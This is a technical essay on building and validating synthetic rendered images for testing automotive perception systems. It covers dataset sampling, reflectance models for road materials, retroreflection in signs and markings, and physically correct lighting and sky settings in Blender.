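Many synthetic datasets build a few virtual places and photograph them many times. R3ST has more than 80,000 frames, but they show two intersections from four viewpoints each, with three car models. Frames that share a background and the same cars tend to fail together. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent images as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r),

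where n is the number of frames, m the number per viewpoint and r the correlation between results from the same viewpoint. With 10,000 frames per viewpoint and a correlation of only 0.01, the 80,000 frames are worth about 800 independent ones for judging performance on other roads.

Synscapes largely avoids repetition because Wrenninge and Unger generated a new street for each of its 25,000 images, drawing new values for the road width, kerb height, number of cars, time of day and many other properties. Some repetition remains because the streets share a limited stock of models. The camera also has the same lens and position in every image, so testers cannot use Synscapes to measure how well a system works with a camera mounted higher or at a different tilt.

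A third design adds rendered cars to a real photograph. In *Mixed Reality Synthetic Data Generation*, Su, Vuong and colleagues start from a traffic camera photograph. They reconstruct the place in 3D from Google Street View panoramas within 40 metres, which gives them the plane of the road and the position of the camera. They work out the direction of the sun from the photograph's time, date and location. They then place car models along paths that real vehicles took, check that no two overlap, and render the cars with Mitsuba, a physically based renderer.

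Without shadows, the cars would seem to float. Su and colleagues therefore render the bare road plane twice, once with the cars (I_all) and once without (I_pl), and darken the photograph I by the ratio of the two:

I_new = I · I_all / I_pl.

If the rendered road has a brightness of 0.8 without the car and 0.2 with it, the ratio is 0.25, and a road pixel with a value of 120 in the photograph drops to 30. The cracks and stains of the real asphalt stay visible in the shadow. The ratio is correct only if the photograph and the renderings encode brightness the same way. Blender has a similar tool, the shadow catcher, which captures the shadows of rendered objects so they can be added to real footage.

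Compositing is very useful for testing because everything except the inserted car is real, and a tester can show the system the same street with and without the car. But the method cannot change the light in the photograph, for example from noon to dusk. The renderer can label only the cars it has added, so people still have to label the real ones. Sielemann and colleagues warn that networks may learn to recognise the edges of pasted objects. A detector that finds inserted cars by these edges could pass the test even if it missed real cars. Su and colleagues judged their results by eye and did not try them on a perception system.

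### Changing one factor at a time

Recorded parameters let a tester examine how much a single factor, such as the height of the sun, affects the results. Real recordings rarely allow this. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of pedestrians in light traffic and 80 percent in dense traffic, regardless of the sun's height. If 80 percent of the low-sun recordings were made in dense rush-hour traffic, but only 20 percent of the high-sun recordings were, the detector scores 82 percent with a low sun and 88 percent with a high sun, a difference due entirely to traffic.

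In symbols, let a be the factor of interest, b everything else in the scene and s the score. The average score for a given value of a is

S(a) = Σ s(a, b) · P(b | a),

summed over all b. In real traffic, P(b | a) changes with a. Wrenninge and Unger drew the parameters of Synscapes independently, so P(b | a) equals P(b) and only a differs between the groups. 7DLabs and Linköping University illustrate this with ten groups sorted by the height of the sun, in which driving speed and pavement width have consistent distributions.

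Wrenninge and Unger examined how a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a set of real street images, performed on 24,000 Synscapes images. They sorted the images by one parameter at a time and found that motion blur, which increases with the speed of the camera car, and the height of the sun had the strongest effects. Blur affected recognition of poles, walls and fences the most and recognition of the road surface the least. Higher kerbs helped the network find the pavement. In a similar analysis of a detector trained on KITTI, a person 80 percent hidden at 10 metres was as hard to find as a fully visible one more than 50 metres away.

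Sorting images into groups puts different streets in each group, and chance alone can make one group harder. With 500 images in each of two groups and an accuracy of around 90 percent, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. Rendering the same 500 scenes with and without the change can detect much smaller effects. If the change turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and none the other way, accuracy also falls by two points, but if either direction were equally likely, all ten would go that way only 1 time in 1,024. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) compared sign designs this way, using three datasets that were identical except for the pictograms.

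Sielemann and colleagues tested how motion blur affects a sign classifier trained on real photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They made three sets of OGRE images, with no blur, medium blur and strong blur. Their main measure, global robustness, is roughly the share of correct answers that a series of statistical tests can certify at a chosen confidence level. They also computed which pixels supported the classifier's answer and what share of that support lay on the sign.

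| Motion blur | Global robustness | Share of support on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Strong | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The drop from 0.90 to 0.84 means that the share not certified as correct rose by more than half, from 10 to 16 percent. The support shifted earlier than the answers did. At medium blur, robustness had fallen by only two points, while the share of support on the sign had fallen by eleven. This could mean that the classifier was starting to rely on the background, which would be a useful early warning, but it could also be partly an artefact. Blur of 10 pixels smears a sign 40 pixels wide over 50, so if the mask follows the sharp outline, some of the sign's own light falls outside the mask.

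The test shows how this classifier responds to simulated blur on rendered signs, but not whether real blur would lower its score by the same six points. Sielemann and colleagues say that test data must meet considerably higher requirements than training data.

### What the sampling ranges leave out

Limits set in the program cause much of the content gap. In the 3D-LaneNet images, the sun is never more than 45 degrees from the zenith, so the dataset has no low winter sun and no sunset. In Karlsruhe, the sun climbs that high only around midday between about April and mid-September. The program also repeats the dashes in broken lane lines at least every 4.5 metres, whereas the standard broken line in the United States, with a 10-foot dash and a 30-foot gap, repeats about every 12 metres.

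Ranges can also greatly exaggerate a weakness. Garnett and colleagues compared their network with a simpler method that assumes a flat road. On the hilly rendered test set, the flat-road assumption cut average precision from 0.952 to 0.566. On real recordings from a separate drive, it cut precision only from 0.918 to 0.894, although position errors beyond 30 metres still grew at least fourfold. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the rendered test scored lane centres and the real one scored painted lane edges, but most of the difference probably comes from the rendered terrain, which has hills of up to 50 metres.

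Some situations can be within the range but hardly ever occur. With a standard deviation of 21 degrees, only about two of the 500 images of a sign on vertical poles show it from more than 60 degrees to the side. An overall accuracy of 99 percent would therefore barely reflect performance at steep viewing angles, and a tester who cares about them has to render more such images. With 500 random draws from 327 environment maps, each sign class will also miss about 70 of the maps.

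Independent sampling can underrepresent conditions that often occur together on real roads. If a low sun and dense traffic each occur in 10 percent of the scenes, they coincide in only 1 percent, although they regularly coincide on winter evenings. A tester who knows how often they coincide on real roads can reweight the scores, but cannot do this for a condition that the program never renders, such as a sunset.

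Hanel and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared four synthetic datasets with Cityscapes. Summer, daylight and sunshine were the most frequent conditions in the synthetic images. Traffic signs appeared mostly near the centre of the synthetic images but clustered at the upper right of the real ones, where a driver in right-hand traffic would expect them.

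## Material parameters for road surfaces, signs, vehicles and clothing

Every surface in a rendered scene needs a BRDF, the function that sets how much light arriving from one direction the surface reflects in another. Nobody has measured this function for most things in a street, so artists start from standard formulas and adjust a few parameters until the result looks right. A wrong value may hardly show under a grey sky, but it can erase a lane line in low sun or make a traffic sign almost a thousand times too dark in headlamp light.

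### Matte and glossy reflection

Renderers usually add a matte part and a glossy part. The matte part is the constant ρ/π, where ρ is the fraction of the light that the surface reflects. Real rough surfaces depart from this. As Oren and Nayar explain in *Generalization of Lambert's Reflectance Model*, they look brighter as the viewer moves closer to the direction of the light. Their model treats the surface as many small matte facets with different slopes. A viewer next to the lamp mostly sees facets that face the lamp, while a viewer on the far side sees the shaded ones. The simplified form of the model multiplies ρ/π by

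A + B · max(0, cos Δφ) · sin θ₁ · tan θ₂.

θ₁ is the larger and θ₂ the smaller of the angles that the light and view directions make with the perpendicular, and Δφ is the angle between the two directions seen from above. The coefficients are A = 1 − 0.5σ²/(σ² + 0.33) and B = 0.45σ²/(σ² + 0.09), where σ is the spread of the slopes in radians.

The glossy part usually comes from a microfacet model, which treats the surface as a collection of tiny mirrors:

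f = D · G · F / (4 cos θᵢ cos θₒ).

A mirror can reflect light from the source to the viewer only if its perpendicular points halfway between the directions to the two. D, the facet distribution, gives the density of such mirrors. G accounts for mirrors that their neighbours shade from the light or hide from the viewer. F, the Fresnel term, is the fraction of light each mirror reflects.

The most common distribution, GGX, has one parameter, α, which grows as the surface gets rougher:

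D = α² / (π · (cos²θₕ · (α² − 1) + 1)²),

where θₕ is the tilt of the required mirrors. The matching shadowing term is

G = 1 / (1 + Λ(θᵢ) + Λ(θₒ)), with Λ(θ) = (√(1 + α² tan²θ) − 1) / 2.

For the Fresnel term, renderers often use an approximation by Christophe Schlick:

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − cos θ)⁵, with F₀ = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))².

In this formula, θ is the angle at which the light meets the tiny mirror, and n is the index of refraction. Glass, with n = 1.5, reflects 4 percent of the light head-on and 41 percent at 80 degrees. For metals the fraction is high and roughly constant at all angles, according to *BRDF Representation and Acquisition*, a survey of reflection models by Guarnera, Guarnera and colleagues.

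### The inputs of Blender's standard material

Blender combines these formulas in one material, the Principled BSDF. Its documentation, *Principled BSDF*, describes the material as a stack of layers based on OpenPBR, an open material standard that several renderers share.

| Input | Effect in the formulas | Use in a street |
|---|---|---|
| Base Color | Sets ρ, or the tint of the reflection for metals | Asphalt, cloth, paint |
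| Roughness | Sets D and G, with α equal to the square of the input | Worn or polished road |
| Metallic | At 1, removes the matte part | Chrome, bare aluminium |
| IOR | Sets n and therefore F₀ | 1.33 for water, 1.5 for glass |
| Coat | Adds a second glossy layer with its own roughness and index | Car lacquer, a film of water |
| Transmission | Lets light through in place of the matte part | Windows |

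Some of the default settings are unsuitable for roads. The matte part has its own roughness setting, which defaults to zero, and the surface lacks the brightening that Oren and Nayar describe until the artist raises that setting. The glossy part offers a choice between plain GGX, which leaves out light that bounces between facets and so makes rough surfaces too dark, and a slower "multiscatter" version that includes it. The material also has inputs for artistic control, such as a tint for the reflections of non-metals, which in reality are white under white light.

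The same material parameters can produce different images in different renderers. Herholz and Siddi's *Adopting Open Standards* compares three implementations of OpenPBR on car paint, sand, velvet and other materials, and finds that the results are close but do not match. One reason is that the standard allows several methods for the same effect, including the darkening of a material under a coat, which accounts for much of a wet road's appearance.

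### What roughness does to a low sun

Suppose the sun stands 10 degrees above the horizon, straight ahead of a camera 1.5 metres above the road. The asphalt has an index of 1.5, and its matte part reflects 10 percent of the light. The point where a perfectly smooth road would mirror the sun lies 8.5 metres ahead. The formulas above give the brightness of the glossy reflection as a multiple of the brightness of the matte part:

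| Roughness | 3 m ahead | 8.5 m ahead | 50 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 20,700 | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 310 | 780 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 22 | 55 |

The road shows a very bright streak at a roughness of 0.2 and a broad sheen at 0.8. An artist might lower the roughness from 0.8 to 0.5 without much thought, but this makes the distant road about 14 times brighter.

The matte reflection of a white lane line, at 60 percent, is six times as bright as that of the asphalt. If both surfaces have the same gloss, the glossy reflection adds the same brightness to each and reduces the contrast between them. At 50 metres, the line is 9 percent brighter than the road if both have a roughness of 0.8, but only 0.6 percent brighter if both have a roughness of 0.5. Whether a lane detector passes a test on such images could therefore depend more on the artist's guess at the roughness than on the detector.

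At the two rougher settings, the road is brighter at 50 metres than at the mirror point. This is a real effect rather than a fault of the model. In *Avanços na Representação de Materiais para Prototipagem Virtual Preditiva*, a thesis on material models for virtual prototypes, Clausen (2022) measured sandblasted aluminium and found that the peak also shifted away from the mirror direction on the rougher samples when light came in at a shallow angle.

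### Measuring reflectance

A gonioreflectometer replaces guesses with direct measurements. It lights a flat sample from a known direction and moves a detector around it. In Clausen's version, the lamp emits parallel light, two motorised axes turn the sample and the detector head, and a spectrometer records each wavelength separately. Each reading gives one value of the BRDF for one pair of lighting and viewing directions.

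A spectroradiometer can be used to check a finished rendering because it measures the radiance from one spot at each wavelength. Clausen built a wooden box with a known lamp inside, measured the light from colour patches with one of these instruments, and compared it with a simulation in the Mitsuba renderer. The largest source of error was the model of how light interacts with the materials, which supports working on reflectance before adding more samples per pixel.

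Cameras measure materials faster because every pixel is a measurement. For the MERL database of 100 materials, researchers photographed spheres, since one picture of a sphere shows the material at many angles. Other laboratories photograph a flat sample from many sides under many lamp positions. *Rendering of Complex Materials for Driving Simulators* (Lefebvre, Kemeny and colleagues, 2005), a paper from the carmaker Renault, uses image sets of this kind from the University of Bonn. Each set covers 81 viewing directions and 81 light directions at 256 by 256 pixels, which comes to 1.3 gigabytes for one material. The researchers compressed the data by a factor of about 2,000 to show the materials in a driving simulator, and some materials visibly lost quality.

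The outermost of those 81 directions are 75 degrees from the perpendicular. A camera 1.5 metres above the road views the asphalt at that angle 5.6 metres ahead, and at larger angles farther away. At the 1,590-pixel focal length used in Synscapes, the point 5.6 metres ahead is 426 pixels below the horizon. If the horizon runs through the middle of an image 720 pixels high, the image extends only 360 pixels below it, so the whole visible road is outside the measured range.

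Measuring at shallow angles is hard because the beam spreads out. The camera sees the road 50 metres ahead at an angle of 1.7 degrees to the surface. A beam 1 centimetre wide arriving at that angle spreads over 33 centimetres, so the sample has to be large and very flat. The light per unit area also falls by a factor of 33, which makes the signal hard to distinguish from noise. Lefebvre and colleagues saw such noise in their own asphalt data, especially for the wet sample. In Clausen's box, too, the relative error at large angles rose steeply as the patches got darker.

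Street-lighting engineers have standard tables that describe how the road reflects light towards an observer looking down at a shallow angle of 1 degree. In class R3, which covers many asphalt roads, the luminance averages 0.07 candelas per square metre for each lux on the road. A purely matte surface would need a reflectance of 22 percent to match this, about twice what one would estimate from a picture of worn asphalt taken from above. The tables assume light from lamps on poles, so they are little help with headlamps.

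### Dry and wet asphalt

Fresh asphalt reflects about 5 percent of light and worn asphalt between 10 and 20 percent, so the base colour alone can be wrong by a factor of four. In headlamp light, the roughness of the matte part matters more than the base colour. Lefebvre and colleagues measured dry asphalt and found that it sends a lot of light back towards the source.

For a patch of road 30 metres ahead, lit by a headlamp at a height of 0.65 metres and seen by a camera at 1.2 metres, Oren and Nayar's simplified formula gives about nine times the brightness of the constant ρ/π if the slopes of the facets have a spread of 30 degrees. An artist who leaves this spread at zero gets a road that is much too dark at night. A pedestrian in dark trousers may then stand out more than in reality if the trousers are lighter than the road behind them, or less if they are darker.

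Water on a road has a flat surface that adds a narrow mirror reflection. Lefebvre and colleagues found this reflection in wet asphalt in place of the strong backward scattering of dry asphalt. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, Schlick's formula gives a smooth film of water a reflectance of 7 percent at 3 metres and 86 percent at 50 metres, so the road still looks like asphalt near the camera but mirrors the sky and tail lamps farther away.

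The film also darkens the asphalt beneath it. Of the scattered light that reaches the film's surface from below, about 47 percent bounces back down, and the asphalt has another chance to absorb it. If the dry surface reflects 10 percent, the fraction that escapes is roughly

0.98 · 0.1 · 0.53 / (1 − 0.047) ≈ 0.055,

where 0.98 is the share of the light that enters the water. The wet asphalt thus appears about half as bright as the dry asphalt, apart from its reflections.

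In Blender, an artist can build a wet road from a darker base under a coat with a refractive index of 1.33 and low roughness. A common mistake is to lower the roughness of the asphalt itself, which gives polished stone with the wrong index and no darkening. Another is to spread the same film over the whole road. Real roads have puddles in the ruts and bare stones between them, so the coat needs a map that varies across the road. Lefebvre and colleagues point out that adding artificial bumps to a measured BRDF is also wrong, because the measurement already includes the effect of the stones.

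### Car paint, glass and clothing

Car paint has a coloured base, often with metal flakes, under a clear lacquer. The lacquer matters most on dark cars. Under an evenly grey sky, the base of a black bonnet may reflect 2 percent of the light, while the lacquer reflects at least 4 percent. Most of the light a camera records from a black car is therefore a reflection of the surroundings. A rendered car looks like dark rubber if the material has no clear coat, and like tinted chrome if its metallic input is set to 1.

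Measured data exist for some paints, including several metallic ones in the MERL database. Guarnera and colleagues list special models for the flakes in metallic paint, one of which describes the binder, pigment particles and flakes separately. They also note that no single model covers car paint, leather, fabric and rubber alike. Individual flakes are invisible from 50 metres away, so an ordinary coated material is probably good enough at that distance.

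The refractive index of glass is easy to set, at about 1.5, but artists get the tint wrong. A clear pane transmits about 92 percent of light. Regulations in many countries allow windscreens and front side windows to transmit as little as 70 percent, and rear windows are often much darker. A pedestrian seen through two clear panes keeps 85 percent of their brightness, compared with 49 percent through two panes at the legal limit.

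Artists often model a window as a single sheet, which a renderer may treat as the surface of a solid block of glass. Since version 5.2, Blender has had a Thin Wall mode that treats the sheet as a pane. Thacker (2026) reports that this mode also fixes an old problem in architectural rendering, in which windows made rooms too dark. It should brighten car interiors too, which matters when testing whether a perception system can detect someone sitting in a parked car.

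The look of rendered clothing depends mainly on the base colour, and the errors are largest for dark fabric. If an artist gives a coat a reflectance of 9 percent when the real one has 3, the coat is three times too bright in any light. A wrong file setting can cause an even larger error. Image files store brightness on a curved scale, on which a reflectance of 3 percent corresponds to a pixel value of about 48 out of 255. If the artist loads the texture as linear data, Blender reads that value as a reflectance of 19 percent, which makes the dark coat mid-grey.

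Fabric also has fine fibres that catch light near the outline of the body, an effect that Blender's Sheen input imitates. Guarnera and colleagues recommend modelling cloth and hair as volumes of fibres for close views but consider a BRDF adequate from farther away, where most pedestrians in a road scene are. Skin needs subsurface scattering because light enters it and leaves a little to the side. Blender has a subsurface scattering method for skin that, according to its manual, comes closer to measurements.

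### How beads and prisms send light back

Traffic signs, road markings and safety vests contain structures that return light towards its source, an effect called retroreflection. A microprism does this with three reflecting faces at right angles to one another, like the corner of a box. Each face reverses one component of the light's direction, so a ray travelling along (x, y, z) leaves along (−x, −y, −z).

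A glass bead works as a lens. It focuses the light on a reflecting layer behind it, and the returning light passes through the bead again and leaves in the opposite direction. A bead of diameter d focuses distant light at a distance of

n · d / (4(n − 1))

from its centre, and its back surface lies at 0.5d. Glass with an index of 2 would focus exactly there. Ordinary glass, with 1.5, focuses at 0.75d, a little behind the bead, and still returns a good deal of light. Under water only the ratio of the two indices counts, which is about 1.13, and the focus moves out to 2.2d. This is why many lane lines almost vanish on a rainy night, and why a wet-road test needs markings that lose most of their retroreflection where the water covers them.

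Engineers describe a sign by its coefficient of retroreflection. This is the luminous intensity that the sign sends in a given direction, divided by the illuminance it receives and by its area, in candelas per lux per square metre. If the sign faces the car, its luminance is this coefficient times the illuminance.

Assume a coefficient of 250, a common minimum for new white high-intensity sheeting. A matte white surface with a reflectance of 0.8 has a luminance of 0.8/π, or 0.25, for each lux. The sheeting is therefore

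250 · π / 0.8 ≈ 980

times brighter towards the source. If the headlamps put 0.1 lux on the sign, the real one has a luminance of 25 candelas per square metre and the matte one 0.025. A night test with matte signs tests the wrong sign. A system may miss a dim sign that would be one of the brightest objects on a real road. It may also read a speed limit that a real camera would have overexposed.

Conservation of energy limits how widely the sheeting can spread this light. Even if it returned all the light it received, it could maintain a value of 250 only within a cone of 0.004 steradians, about 2 degrees to each side of the source. For a camera 0.7 metres above the headlamps, the angle at the sign between the lamps and the camera is 0.4 degrees at 100 metres and 2 degrees at 20 metres. A sign can therefore get darker relative to the light it receives as the car approaches. Rendering the sign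 with a fixed bright colour, or as a light source, does not reproduce this effect.

### Lane markings in headlamp light

For road markings, engineers quote the luminance per lux of headlamp light, with the lux measured on a plane facing the lamp. The European standard, EN 1436, uses the same geometry as the asphalt example, with a lamp at 0.65 metres, an observer at 1.2 metres and a marking 30 metres ahead. One of its classes requires at least 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux. A matte white line with a reflectance of 0.6 reaches only 4, because the light arrives 1.2 degrees above the surface and spreads over a large area.

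Matte asphalt with a reflectance of 0.1 reaches 0.7 in the same unit, but about 6 with the backward scattering from the earlier example. If an artist adds this scattering to the asphalt but leaves the white line matte, the line appears darker than the asphalt. A lane detector's failure on this image is not evidence of how it performs on real roads.

The BRDF of markings under other lighting is less well known. Spieringhs, Audenaert and colleagues (2023), in *Road marking BRDF model applicable for a wide range of incident illumination conditions*, measured retroreflective materials with a luminance camera in a goniophotometer, over the wide range of angles relevant to street lamps. Their formula, RetroPhong, fitted the data better than the other models they tried. Its root mean square error stayed below 0.13, or 4 percent on a normalised scale, and its correlation with the data was above 0.8.

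An error of 0.13 per steradian is about half the BRDF of a matte white surface, which is about 0.25. It is small compared with a retroreflective peak but large in directions where the marking is dim. The model seems suitable for streets lit by lamps, but its accuracy for headlamp light that grazes the road is less certain because the measurements focused on light from above.

### Formulas for retroreflection

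Modelling every bead or prism is the most direct approach, but it works badly in a path tracer. As with caustics, shadow rays don't help, so paths have to hit the headlamp by chance. A 0.02-square-metre lamp 50 metres away covers 8 millionths of a steradian. If the returning rays spread over 0.004 steradians, one path in 500 hits the lamp, and the sign comes out extremely noisy. Renderers therefore need a formula that gives the brightness directly.

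In *A physically-based BRDF model for retroreflection*, Guo and Pan (2017) derived a BRDF model from the optics of prismatic sheeting. They worked out which part of each prism returns light, then added the mirror reflection from the front surface and a matte component. Portsmouth, Raab and colleagues (2026) say this model covers only perfect retroreflection, and they propose a simpler one in *The Minimal Retroreflective Microfacet Model*.

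Their idea is to keep the usual microfacet formula and change one input. Before the program evaluates the formula, it replaces the direction v towards the viewer by its mirror image v′ about the surface's perpendicular:

f_retro(v, l) = f(v′, l).

The ordinary formula peaks when the viewer is in the mirror direction of the light l. Replacing v with v′ moves the peak to where the viewer is next to the lamp. The total reflected light stays the same, so the new model conserves energy if the old one does. Portsmouth and colleagues also prove that the new model is reciprocal for all common facet distributions.

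The approach builds on *BRDF Measurements and Analysis of Retroreflective Materials* (2014), in which Belcour, Pacanowski and colleagues measured such materials and introduced the vector halfway between v′ and l. The new model is a reasonably good match for their data on a yellow tape lit from 15, 30 and 60 degrees when the roughness is 0.23 and F₀ is 0.19.

Copying those values to a traffic sign would be a mistake. The model's peak, seen straight on, is F/(4πα²). If α is the square of the roughness, the fitted values give a peak of only about 5, a fiftieth of the value for the sheeting in the example. The tape may be less retroreflective, or the instrument may have blurred a very narrow peak. To reach 250 with F = 1, α must be 0.018, which means a roughness of 0.13. The coefficient then falls to about 232 for the camera at 100 metres and to 65 at 20 metres. Real sheeting follows its own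 curve, so it is better to fit the roughness to the manufacturer's values at two or three angles.

The model also reproduces how retroreflective material looks on curved objects. When the light is beside the camera, the whole visible surface lights up because every point sends light back, whereas a curved glossy object shows only a small highlight. The bands on a safety vest should therefore shine across the full width of the chest. EN ISO 20471, the standard for such clothing, requires a coefficient of 330 for the bands, which is higher than that of the sign in the example.

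### What Blender offers

The Principled BSDF has no input for retroreflection. *Blender 5.3* (Beier, 2026) highlights, among the additions to Cycles in that version, dispersion, which splits light into colours but does not reproduce the retroreflection of signs.

An early *MaterialX Retro Reflective BSDF Proposal* suggested a separate building block for retroreflection in MaterialX, a format for exchanging materials between programs. It used a formula from 2006 that was not reciprocal, and corrected this by computing two distributions and taking the smaller one, which loses a little light. MaterialX has since adopted the simpler model as an on/off switch in its existing glossy materials, and the specification leaves the switch off by default. In February 2026, Portsmouth's *Add specular_retroreflectivity parameter* added a matching parameter to the development branch for OpenPBR 1.2. The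 parameter applies to both metals and non-metals, partly because bicycle reflectors appear to be made entirely of moulded plastic.

Cycles supports none of this yet. Herholz and Siddi describe work on OpenPBR 1.1.1, which predates the retroreflection parameter. Cycles can also run MaterialX materials after converting them to Open Shading Language, a material language. But the code change *Add retroreflective to specular BSDFs* makes the retroreflection switch work only in GLSL, the language of real-time graphics. The Open Shading Language version accepts the switch but ignores it, so a sign with the right setting could still look matte.

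Until that changes, Blender users have to build the effect themselves. The Blender Artists forum thread *Cycles Retroreflective Sheeting* presents one such material. Another way is to feed the direction towards the viewer into the Normal input of a metallic material. Every point then behaves like a mirror facing the camera and returns light from a headlamp near the camera. With a roughness of 0.13, the peak should again be about 250. Such a sign would look almost black by day, so the artist has to mix in an ordinary matte material. In an equal mix, the roughness has to drop to about 0.11 to keep the same peak. This method does not reproduce the loss of brightness when a sign turns away from the road.

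Cornetto and Suway (2020), in *Simulation of Retroreflective Materials in a Physically Based Rendering (PBR) Engine*, explain how to model the optics of these materials in such an engine, and warn that animations made without understanding those optics can be inaccurate and unfair. Testers should check any home-made material before relying on it in a test. They can place a small lamp right beside the virtual camera, adjust it until the sign receives 1 lux, and read the luminance from the unprocessed image. The reading should be close to 250 candelas per square metre; a reading of 0.25 means the sign is still matte. The luminance should also fall as the lamp moves sideways in steps of half a degree.

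## Lighting a road scene by day and by night

Making a headlamp ten times too weak darkens a rendered coat as much as making the coat's reflectance ten times too low. By day, almost all the light comes from the sun and sky, which a few numbers describe well. At night, the light comes from many small lamps with complicated beams, which take much more work to reproduce.

### From watts to lux and candelas

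Manufacturers describe a lamp in lumens, the total visible light it emits, or in candelas, the light it emits per steradian in a given direction. A lamp of I candelas puts I/d² lux on a surface that faces it from d metres away. Blender's *Light Objects* instead gives the strength of point, spot and area lights in watts, and that of the sun in watts per square metre. These are watts of visible light, not of electricity. An 800-lumen LED bulb draws around 9 watts, according to Real-Time Rendering's *Physical Units for Lights*, but Blender's table of typical lamps lists it at 2.1 watts.

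The number of lumens in a watt depends on the colour of the light. It is 683 for pure green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres and lower for white light. BeamNG's *Physically Based Lighting*, the documentation of a driving simulator, describes a convention that applies the factor K = 683 to all light and is compatible with Blender. It leads to these conversions:

| Light in Blender | Setting | Photometric value |
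|---|---|---|
| Point | P watts | K · P/4π candelas in every direction |
| Spot | P watts | K · P/4π candelas inside the cone |
| Sun | S watts per square metre | K · S lux on a surface facing the sun |
| Area light of A square metres | P watts | K · P/(π · A) candelas per square metre |
| Emitting material | Strength s | K · s candelas per square metre |

The formula for area lights assumes that the surface looks equally bright from every angle, as a matte surface does. A brake lamp with a luminance of 5,000 candelas per square metre needs an emission strength of 7.3.

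Cycles computes with three colour channels instead of a spectrum, so a watt in Cycles has no fixed number of lumens, and the user can choose K. Any K preserves the balance between the lights if the user applies it to all of them, but the values in Blender's table do not share one K. The table lists 1,000 watts per square metre for the sun in a clear sky, which is roughly the total power of sunlight, including the infrared. With K = 683, this gives 683,000 lux, almost seven times the real value, while the LED bulb comes out only 1.8 times too bright. A user who takes both values from the table therefore gets a sun that is nearly four times too strong compared with the bulb. For 100,000 lux with K = 683, the sun should have a strength of 146.

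Spotlight power is also easy to misjudge, because the wattage is the power the lamp would emit if it shone in all directions. One watt therefore always gives 54.35 candelas, however narrow the cone. Blender's suggested settings for a 5,000-lumen car headlight are 22 watts and a cone of 125 degrees, which yield about 1,200 candelas and, over the whole cone, some 4,000 lumens. The total is about right, but a real headlamp concentrates its light and can easily reach 20,000 candelas in the middle of the beam. A pedestrian 50 metres away therefore receives 0.5 lux from the suggested spotlight instead of 8. To match the real headlamp, the user has to raise the power to 368 watts as well as narrow the cone, because narrowing alone only removes light from the edges.

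The units change again when a scene moves to another engine. glTF, a common exchange format, uses candelas for point lights and spotlights, lux for the sun and candelas per square metre for glowing materials, according to Unity's *Physical Light Units in glTF™*. Blender's *glTF importer/exporter* has a "raw" mode that exports Blender's numbers unchanged, so a 368-watt headlamp would arrive as 368 candelas, 54 times too weak. Anyone comparing renders of one scene from two engines should rule out this error first.

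### Checks against real measurements

Several tests of these conversions come from accident reconstruction, where experts must show a court what a driver could have seen. In *Validation of the Cycles Engine for Creation of Physically Correct Lighting Models* (2019), published by the engineering society SAE, Cornetto and Suway defined and validated the relation between strength in Cycles and photometric quantities. They also examined lamp size, which together with strength determines radiance. Vega and Suway (2023), in *Validation of the Arnold Render for Creation of Physically Correct Lighting Models*, did the same for Arnold, a renderer used with the 3D program 3ds Max, and their results match the earlier ones. Both papers conclude that each renderer's light follows physics. This is good evidence for simple lamps, but it does not cover the beam of a particular headlamp.

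A renderer can calculate light correctly and still produce wrong pixel values if the software then adapts the image for viewing on a screen. For a thesis at Bologna, *Virtual Prototyping for Machine Vision Systems*, Hui (2025) placed an LED lamp in front of a board of 40 by 30 centimetres, measured the illuminance every 3 centimetres and rendered the same arrangement in Blender's Cycles renderer. At first the rendered patch of light was too small and its edge too sharp. Hui corrected this by setting Blender's colour management to "Raw", with a gamma of 1, after which the pixel values rose linearly with the measured lux.

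Hui then fitted a straight line to the readings at two lamp currents and used it to predict the readings at a third. The predictions followed the measured pattern with some error. The fitted line misses the origin, although zero light should give a pixel value of zero. Stray light in the laboratory or a small error in the beam could explain this. Radiance for test images is best saved in a floating-point file, with brightness left to the camera model. When realistic lamps look too bright or too dim, Blender recommends adjusting the exposure, which is better than changing the lamps.

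### Where the sun stands

The height h of the sun above the horizon follows from

sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H,

where φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north of the equator, which varies between −23.4 and +23.4 degrees over the year, and H is the time from solar noon, at 15 degrees per hour. Blender's *Sun Position* describes an add-on that does this calculation from the coordinates, date and time, using the method of an online calculator from a US government laboratory. The user also has to tell it which way is north in the scene, and has to get the time zone and daylight saving time right.

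An hour's error matters most when the sun is low. At the equinox in Karlsruhe, at 49 degrees north, the sun is 19 degrees above the horizon four hours after solar noon, and a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian casts a 4.9-metre shadow. An hour later, the sun is at 10 degrees and the shadow is 9.9 metres long. The shadow has also turned by 12 degrees, so it may cross a lane line that it did not reach before.

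Barreiro, Carter and Hashemian (2024), in *Validating the Sun System in Blender for Recreating Shadows*, compared Blender's shadows with real ones. They laser-scanned a car park and photographed it from a tripod at various times of day. They built a 3D model from the scan and set Blender's sun to the date and time of each photograph. After removing the lens distortion from the photographs, they aligned them with the model and rendered the same views in Cycles. They found the sun's position adequate and concluded that the method can accurately determine the position and size of a known object's shadow. A similar test of 3ds Max, *Validating the Sun System in 3ds Max for Recreating Shadows* (2025), had the same result.

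These comparisons cover the outline of a shadow but not its darkness. If the sun adds 100,000 lux to 20,000 from a blue sky, the sunlit road receives six times as much light as the shaded part. With twice as much light from the sky, the ratio falls to 3.5, although the outline stays the same. The edge of the shadow also needs the right softness. The sun is about half a degree wide, so when it is 19 degrees above the horizon, the shadow of the pedestrian's head fades out over about 15 centimetres of road. Blender has a setting for the sun's angular size, and at zero every shadow has a perfectly sharp edge.

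### Sky models

An analytic sky model calculates the colour and brightness of the sky in every direction from the height of the sun and the state of the air. The models in Blender's *Sky Texture Node* differ mainly in how they treat scattering, the deflection of sunlight by air molecules and droplets. The older "Single Scattering" model includes light deflected once. "Multiple Scattering" also includes light deflected several times, and Blender's manual calls it the most accurate. The difference should be greatest at dusk, when sunlight travels farther through the air. Users in the forum thread *Multiple Scattering Sky Texture* complained of an odd green and yellow twilight in the older model and welcomed its successor, introduced in Blender 5.0.

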